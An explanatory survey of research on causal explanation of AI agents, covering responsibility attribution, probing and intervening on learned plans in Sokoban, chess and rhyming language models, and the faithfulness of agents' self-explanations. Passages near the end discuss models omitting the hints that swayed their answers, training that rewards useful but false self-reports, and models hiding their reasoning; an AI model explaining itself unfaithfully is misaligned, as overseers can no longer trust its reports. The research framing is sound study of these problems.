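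To measure the full effect of a mistake, we also have to undo any changes it made to the environment. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and we edit only its record of what it did, the agent will continue with the file still missing. We have to restore the file as well or go back to a point before the deletion.

### Responsibility among several agents

When several agents work together, a single step can involve more than one of them. In one of the Who&When runs that Ma and colleagues examined, a coordinating agent told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated and did not report the problem, so blaming only one of the two agents would be misleading.

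Some methods measure each agent's effect on the team's result. Liu and Li (2026) describe one called C3 in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. C3 keeps the history up to an agent's decision, samples other messages or actions for that agent, and compares the outcomes. Weinberg uses Shapley values to divide the result among agents, just as Shah divides it among steps.

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from actual causes instead. A decentralized partially observable MDP extends the MDP to several agents that each see only part of the situation and choose their own actions. They express this model as a structural causal model and give a definition of actual causes that accounts for how one agent's actions depend on another's. They argue that an agent's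 share of responsibility should reflect how many actual causes it takes part in and its ability to manipulate that share.

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score, 1/(1 + k), shows how such manipulation could work. Here k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action being scored. Suppose a packing robot mislabels a parcel, and the delivery fails for that reason alone. The outcome already depends on the label, so k = 0 and the mistake has responsibility 1. Now suppose the robot also packs the parcel so badly that the contents would have broken anyway. Either mistake alone would ruin the delivery, so k = 1 for each and each has responsibility 1/2. If the robot's share is the score of its most responsible action, the second mistake halves it. With ten mistakes that would each ruin the delivery, its share would be 1/10.

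Treating all of an agent's decisions as a single variable removes this advantage. Correcting the packing robot's whole behaviour would have saved the delivery, so its responsibility is 1 no matter how many mistakes it made. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that extend earlier responsibility scores to address both of their concerns.

Finding the actual causes of a failure can require searching a very large number of combinations of actions. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising combinations, and calculate each agent's responsibility from the causes the search finds. If the search stops before finding every cause, the calculated responsibility can be wrong.

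## Interventions on a network's internal plan

Replaying a run with one step changed can show that the step mattered, but not how the agent came to choose it. If the agent is a planner, engineers can read its plan. A network trained by model-free reinforcement learning has only activations, the numbers its units compute on the way from input to output. If some of these numbers amount to a plan, the explanation "it went left so that it could push the box up later" may be true of the network. Otherwise, the explanation only describes how the behaviour looks.

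### What would count as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This suggests three signs of planning to look for in a network. First, the network should represent later actions before the agent takes them. Second, this representation should change, and normally improve, when the network has more time to compute. Third, if an experimenter alters the representation, the agent should follow the altered plan.

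A network can plan in this sense without a full search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use "search" only for generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network might instead hold one plan and keep correcting it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

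Researchers usually use a probe to look for a plan. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. A linear probe has a vector wₖ for each possible answer k. It scores each answer by the dot product wₖ · g, where g is the vector of activations, and predicts the answer with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, the parcel robot's warning lamp predicts the robot's turn without affecting it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

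To test whether a network uses the information, researchers treat the network as a causal model in which each activation depends on earlier ones. They replace an activation with a different value, run the rest of the network, and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a model-free network that plays Sokoban well. The version in the experiments below has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a "tick". Having the agent stand still for six extra "thinking steps" at the start raises its success rate by 4.7%.

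Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two concepts for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. A probe might work out the answer from the positions of the walls and boxes, so other probes that saw only the board served as a baseline. The probes that read the activations did much better.

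The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a longer route sometimes replaces a blocked one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks of computation. The plan therefore exists before the agent acts and improves with further computation.

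### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels the agent can walk to the boxes by either route, and in "Box-Shortcut" levels it can push the last box by either route. They designed 25 levels of each type and expanded these to 200 with reflections and rotations. Normally the agent takes the short route.

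The intervention adds a probe's vector to the activations for a square, g ← g + wₖ. The experimenters added the "never" vector on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
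|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The trained vectors still succeeded much more often at every layer, with the clearest difference for box pushing in layer 3.

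### Probes that predict but do not control

Handmade levels with two routes are an easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels from the hardest standard set and trained their own DRC network. Their intervention makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector. If the score is already above α, the intervention changes nothing. For probes that predict directions, the intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

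| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (F1) | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 measures accuracy and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 100. The causal effect is the share of interventions after which the agent acted as the intervention directed. Some altered pushes would have left a box stuck, and the network tended not to make them, so the best-case figure counts a success if any of the alternative directions works.

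All the probes except one score above 70 for prediction, but only the probe for box pushes has a strong causal effect. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps but has an even weaker causal effect. Someone who judged by prediction alone would conclude that the network uses several kinds of information in its decisions, when the evidence supports only one.

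The box-push probe also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a circle began (an F1 of 51, against 68 at comparable moments) and then improved faster than usual. When they made the agent stand still instead of starting a circle, it later followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles evidently serve mainly to give the network time to finish its plan.

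### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 "path channels". A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

The network's weights show how it constructs a path:

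- Some weights activate squares beside the boxes and targets, which starts a path at both ends.
- Others, the "plan extension kernels", lengthen a path one square at a time.
- An obstacle produces negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing it.
- Where two paths for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active.

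The network usually selects the shorter path because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers found the same elements in four other networks they had trained separately.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they found no values attached to competing plans. The later results suggest that it does something closer to search, since partial paths compete and their strengths act somewhat like values. However, these strengths do not reflect the cost of each step.

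Changing the path channels directly had the intended effect in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% at best for the corresponding probes. A failed intervention with a probe vector is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the information, because the vector may mix the relevant channels with others that only correlate with them. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. This may be why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent so reliably in their Agent-Shortcut levels, where it was only walking.

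### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

Their method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They altered each puzzle's board slightly, for instance by adding a piece, in a way that strongly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

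The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered unusually often. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the altered square and the destination of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons.

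They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection, a single number, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

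### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the last word of the second line before starting that line, or only when it reaches the end. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found active features (patterns of activation that usually stand for one concept each) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Suppressing these and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only if they did so at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

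The result does not hold for every model. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested. They then patched in the line-break activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, and the rhyme changed only when they patched the last word of the first line. Of the three models, only Gemma uses the rhyme information at the line break.

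Even Gemma may be carrying forward a rhyming sound without having chosen a word. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a plan both to cause a particular later word or concept ("forward planning") and to shape the words in between so that they lead up to it ("backward planning"). They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. But the steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests for backward planning in a similar way, by removing the first line of the couplet and checking whether the model still completes the second line with the right rhyme.

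Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" before "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are active before it writes the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped in cases where a model had failed.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on four small open models and found no plan at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the entire state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Adding a word's feature there made the word open the new line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin estimates that his models are hundreds of times smaller than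 Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he does not regard the result as a refutation. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B.

### Could the intervention mislead?

Editing activations may create a state that the network never produces by itself, just as blurring part of an Atari screen creates an image that never occurs in the game. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect this happened in some of their tests, where they changed the plan on one square but left contradictory information on its neighbours.

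One reply is that a malfunctioning agent would rarely solve a difficult puzzle by exactly the route the experimenter chose. Patching also helps because it inserts activations from a real run, although their combination with the rest of the network may still be new. To test the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a gentler intervention that erased only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of them, and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

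Steering raises a different problem, because a direction that can control behaviour may normally play no part in it. In Jacopin's experiments, steering with rhyme features just before the rhyming word raised the probability of a target word in Gemma 2 2B from almost nothing to 0.48. But neither the features he added nor those he suppressed were active at that position in an undisturbed run, so the experiment does not show how the model normally chooses a word.

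Removing or replacing activity already in the network gives better evidence that the network normally uses it than steering alone does, so the path-channel and chess experiments are more convincing on this point. But this test can miss a cause that has a backup. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui saw no effect when they patched any single attention head, a component that moves information between positions. Patching the five heads that attended most strongly to the rhyming word changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. As with the robot that had two reasons to return to base, the outcome depends on the parts together, but no single part passes the but-for test.

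A simpler rule might also produce the same results. The "accountant" features might directly raise the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while changing these, and the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features. In chess, the network might recognize a familiar pattern instead of looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues tried to rule out simple patterns by choosing puzzles and board changes that a weaker network fails on, but a stronger network may have learned more patterns. It is harder to explain by pattern recognition why the later move's square, and the connection leading back from it, are important.

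The evidence against a simple rule is strongest in Sokoban, because researchers can see how the weights extend and erase paths. They trained the network only on 10 × 10 grids, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilizes longer paths. A network that had only memorized positions would be unlikely to solve a level that much larger than those it trained on.

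### When the plan does not decide the move

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles whose solution was Leela's top choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten puzzles" and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Leela still represented the later move, and interfering with that representation still made the correct first move less likely.

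Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The steering therefore does more than restore suppressed answers, and may simply lead to riskier play, which suits puzzles with many sacrifices.

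The look-ahead tests give similar results whether or not the network plays the move it found by looking ahead. So to explain a particular move by look-ahead, an analyst also has to check that interfering with the look-ahead changes the move the network plays.

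## Agents that explain themselves

Someone who wants to know why the parcel robot turned left could also ask the robot. If it uses stored goals, beliefs and plans to choose its actions, a program can extract the reasons from them. If it is a neural network, engineers can train it to report on itself as it acts. If it runs on a language model, it can write an explanation the same way it writes any other text. How much we can trust the answer depends on how closely the process that produced it is connected to the process that produced the turn.

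### Reading off goals and beliefs

BDI agents, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, choose actions from plans that a programmer has written. Beliefs are what the agent holds to be true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents the goals and plans as a tree. The agent has to carry out every branch at some points in the tree and chooses one branch at others. Where it chooses, a branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

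In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has poor coffee for free, but getting it requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has decent free coffee in her office, if she is there. A shop sells good, expensive coffee. The agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the program lists six factors:

- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
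- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When the user asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation includes only that the agent has a card and prefers to use it. The program drops goals and conditions that apply equally to both actions. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. When the user does not name a foil, the program finds the other actions that were possible at that point and keeps every factor relevant to at least one of them. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed about the same once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

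These explanations describe the agent's real decision procedure, since the agent chooses by checking the conditions in the tree. But the program does not test its claims by intervention. It lists Ann's absence without checking whether the agent would have gone to her office if she had been there. In the basic version, it also infers preferences from choices. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the program concludes that it preferred the kitchen. That conclusion would be false for an agent that picks at random among the available plans. Programmers can avoid this error by storing in the tree what each option is worth to the agent.

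Winikoff also tested explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. Median trust on a five-point scale was significantly higher with contrastive explanations (3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone) than with full explanations (3.0 and 3.17). People given no explanation had median ratings of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either group's. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given no explanation.

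When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others. A badly chosen foil may be one reason for the mixed results. One explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, an alternative participants may never have considered. Because of this comparison, the explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip.

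### Causal Self-Talk

A network trained by reinforcement learning has no tree to read. Engineers can add a decoder, which translates the network's internal state into a readable report but, like a probe, does not show that the network acts on the information. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness:

- Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour fits its report when nobody interferes.
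- Causal faithfulness is the degree to which, after an experimenter replaces the report with a different one, the agent's behaviour fits the new report rather than the old one.

In the terms of Pearl's framework, the first depends on observational probabilities and the second on interventional ones. A plain decoder can be correlationally faithful but never causally faithful, because no path leads from the report to the action. At each step, the agent updates its memory m from the new observation x, and its memory determines its action:

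mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ)

The decoder computes a report zₜ from mₜ, and nothing further happens to the report. An obvious remedy is to give it back to the agent as an extra input:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

Now there is a path from the report to the action, but training gives the agent no reason to use it. Everything in the report came from the memory mₜ, which the agent still has. The report may even be less reliable than the memory, because the decoder samples it from a probability distribution. So if an experimenter swaps the report, the agent can ignore the change and keep acting on its memory.

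Roy and colleagues solve this problem by making the agent forget. During training, they replace its memory with the memory from an earlier moment s in the same episode, but give it the current report:

m̃ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₛ)

The agent can now find out what it has learned since moment s only from the report or by looking again. This gives it a reason to read the report, and it gives the decoder a reason to put useful information there. The method, Causal Self-Talk (CST), has three variants, which differ in what the agent should do after its memory has gone back:

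- In CST-RL, the agent continues to act in the environment, and reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much reward as possible.
- In CST-MR, its new memory should match the one it would have had without the interruption. Training minimizes ‖m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖², the squared distance between the two.
- In CST-PD, it should choose each action with the same probability as the uninterrupted agent, both immediately and in later steps.

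CST-RL needs new runs in which the agent acts after losing its memory. The other two variants can use recordings of ordinary runs.

### Finding the right duck

Roy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. The ducks look identical but have different tags ("dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork"), and the agent can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. At the start of each trial, the agent is in the central room and receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the correct one earns a reward. Before each trial, the program shuffles the tags with probability 0.1. To do well over an episode of 5,000 steps, the agent therefore has to remember where the tags are and notice when they have moved.

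The agent reports where the tags are. In one version, it names a room for each of the four tags. In the other, it produces a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, of the form "The dax is in the red room". The researchers trained the reports on the true locations. Whenever they reset the agent's memory, they returned it to its state at the start of the episode.

To measure correlational faithfulness, they recorded the probability that the report assigned to the room the agent visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they began each trial by inserting a report that located the wanted tag in a random room, then checked whether the agent went there.

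When reports covered all four tags, CST agents and agents with decoders had similar correlational faithfulness. The plain decoder had no causal faithfulness, as expected, and feeding its report back into the agent raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. All three CST variants raised it substantially. When the reports were sentences, the improvement was large for CST-RL and moderate for CST-PD, while CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or had little effect. Sentences may have worked less well because each one covers only one tag.

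In another test, the program shuffled the tags before every trial and the researchers inserted a correct report. CST agents could use the report to find the right duck, so people can also use the report to guide the agents.

These results are limited because an inserted report works only if the experimenters also reset the agent's memory. The test therefore shows what the agent does when the report is its main source of information. In an ordinary run, the memory and the report usually agree, and the agent might rely on the memory alone. Roy and colleagues suggest also resetting the memory to later moments, to train the agent to combine an inserted report with what it still remembers, but did not try it.

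CST-RL also rewards reports for being useful rather than true. A parcel robot trained this way might learn to report a low battery whenever turning left is best, because that report makes its forgetful self turn left. In the duck task, the most useful report is also true, and the researchers train the report on true locations as well. They warn that in other tasks the most useful report may be false. CST-PD is less prone to this problem because it trains the agent to reproduce its existing behaviour.

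The reports also cover only the agent's beliefs about the world. Someone has to know the agent was looking for the dax before "The dax is in the red room" explains why it went there. Roy and colleagues expect that the same method could produce reports on goals and plans if it had suitable training data.

### The standard test for language models

A language model can explain its answers without special training, and its explanations often sound convincing. To test whether they are faithful, researchers usually change one factor in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the factor.

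Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to decide whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful". The experimenters then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. There are four possible outcomes:

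| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation does not mention "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to "to take credit" | Faithful: the word made the difference, and the explanation includes it | Unfaithful: the explanation leaves out the word that made the difference |
| Answer stays "to be helpful" | Unfaithful: the explanation credits a word that made no difference | Faithful: the explanation leaves out a word that made no difference |

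Some earlier tests considered only the cases where the answer changed, so a model could pass by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues use all four outcomes and calculate the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose that the inserted word changes the answer in 100 cases and does not in another 100. If the model mentions it in 60 of the first 100 and 20 of the others, the correlation is

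(60 × 80 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 80 × 120) ≈ 0.41

A model that always or never mentions the word has no correlation between the two, and scores zero.

The test has the same weakness as the but-for test. If a model already has a sufficient reason for its answer and an inserted word supplies another, the answer stays the same. An explanation that mentions both reasons then counts as unfaithful, although it may be accurate.

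Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's answer can also change for trivial reasons, such as the removal of a comma, and can differ between runs on the same input. A model may also give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on general knowledge. Experimenters can reduce the first two problems by repeating each question and comparing the effects of meaningful changes with those of neutral ones.

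### Prediction, editing and wording

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ask models to edit a text so that their own classification of it changes, then have them classify the edited text. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tests whether a model's reports about its own state change when the surrounding wording changes but the task stays the same.

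| Study | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | 18, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 7,000 pairs of similar questions with two possible answers | Explanations eliminate 11–37% of observers' errors |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | 10 Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models | Film reviews and pairs of sentences | The success rate of edits rises by 12 points per doubling of model size |
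| Szeider | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | An impossible task with many steps | Reported strain falls by 1.17 on a seven-point scale after the model uses a tool that does not help |
| Cheah and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Questions with an inserted word or hint | Training raises the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.664 |

In one of the tasks that Mayne and colleagues use, a model reads a patient's profile and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. The observers, five other language models, see this answer and predict what the model will answer for a real patient whose profile differs in at most two features. They do this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

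(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Average scores ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for predictions of diabetes. No explanation could have produced a perfect score, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible score was about 78% and the actual score was 36%.

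In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

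Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are much better at changing their own classifications. However, a model can do this without any self-knowledge. To switch its classification of a film review from positive to negative, it only has to write a review that any competent reader would find negative. Larger models also made more of their edits to the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, which fits this interpretation. Prompting models to identify the key words before editing brought their edits closer to the human annotations but did not make them more successful at changing their classifications.

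### Supplying the missing fact

A contrastive explanation can suggest how to test it. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that a fact was missing, an experimenter can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with questions about people and films. In one case, a model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film, whereas an unrelated sentence of similar length made no difference.

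Across 387 such cases with three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the unrelated sentence (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not significant in three other models, or in the original three when they chose among six options instead of four. In the six-option version, an unrelated sentence had more effect when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. The models may therefore have been responding to any change in a competing option they were already considering. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact that the model called missing was already in the profile.

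### Training models to explain faithfully

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to mention an inserted word or hint if and only if it had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation rose to 0.536 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose to 0.664 and 0.607. The models also did well on hints in questions from other datasets. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other, although Llama trained on words scored 0.178 on hints.

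A second form of training taught the models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this but still left influential insertions out of their explanations, so the ability to recognize an influence is evidently separate from the tendency to mention it.

The size of these improvements is uncertain. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions influenced the untrained models and used the same labels throughout training, even though the models' answers could change as they trained. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the answers shifting to fit the old labels. The published scores for hints are also identical for the two forms of training, which suggests a copying error.

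*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give answers that depend on the reasoning steps it writes before them, a goal closer to Roy and colleagues' causal faithfulness. It replaces one step with an irrelevant fact, lets the model continue, and measures how much the log probability of the model's original answer falls. It then trains the model on continuations in which the replacement had a clear effect.

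The average fall grew for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Mistral-7B on general-knowledge questions, it rose from 0.07 to 0.72, which means that replacing a step now typically makes the original answer about half as likely, rather than about 7% less likely. Accuracy mostly changed little, but Mistral scored 41% on school mathematics, compared with 50% for a version trained only to answer correctly.

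A model that notices an irrelevant step and recovers from it scores badly on this measure, so the training may discourage models from correcting their mistakes. The measure also does not cover what led to the steps. A model might follow its written reasoning exactly but never mention the hint that made it reason that way.

### Do models have privileged access?

A model has privileged access if it has information about its own decisions that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations helped observers more, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). Some models might have an advantage because they can refer to the reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma models do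 not write such reasoning.

The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small. Other models' explanations scored 88% to 95% as high, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have such access. They argue that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without information about how it reached its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

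The results of Mayne and colleagues are inconclusive, because the advantage could come from a confounder. A model that generally treats age as important in heart disease will tend to base its diagnoses on age and to mention age when explaining them. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than another model's explanations would, even if it never examined how it reached a particular answer.

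Planting a concept inside the network avoids this problem, because the experimenter chooses the concept. In work cited by Mayne and colleagues, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable setting. This is evidence that a model can sometimes report on its own activations, but noticing a planted concept is easier than identifying which of many normal activations led to a decision.

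### Was the explanation computed from the cause?

Suppose that the word "secretly" changes the model's answer and the explanation mentions it. The model may have drawn on whatever changed its answer, or it may have reread the question, seen an unusual word and inferred, as any reader could, that the word explains the answer. Both processes produce the same text, so a model can pass the standard test either way.

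Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a failed test is ambiguous too. If the explanation omits the cause, the process that wrote it may have had no access to the cause, or may have used it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh investigated this with multiple-choice questions that included a sentence falsely reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the study attributed it to the hint in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

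Eftekharizadeh then examined the networks' activations as they wrote their explanations. In the strongest case in the main analysis, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the hint had named (R² = 0.95). Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than a random change did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the hint had named.

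The fourth model passed this kind of control on one measure, but the changes to its activations differed in size, which confounded the comparison. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access to the hint is "not established", since the explanation might depend on the hint through a route that the experiments did not test.

The same doubt applies to training. A model that learns to mention influential words may have learned to examine its own decisions, or only to guess which words would sway a model like itself. A good guess may be enough for someone who just wants to predict the model's answers, but it is less reassuring if the model has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unclear how faithfulness in ordinary settings relates to faithfulness when a model may be trying to hide its reasoning.

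### Single answers and long runs

In most of this evidence on language models, the model reads one question, gives one answer and explains it. An agent that explains step 40 of a task may have to refer to a file it read at step 3 or a plan it abandoned at step 20. The tests by Mayne, Kalyvas, Cheah, Rastogi, Eftekharizadeh and their colleagues do not show whether a model can do this. Roy and colleagues studied an agent that acts over thousands of steps, but it only had to keep track of four tags for its reports.

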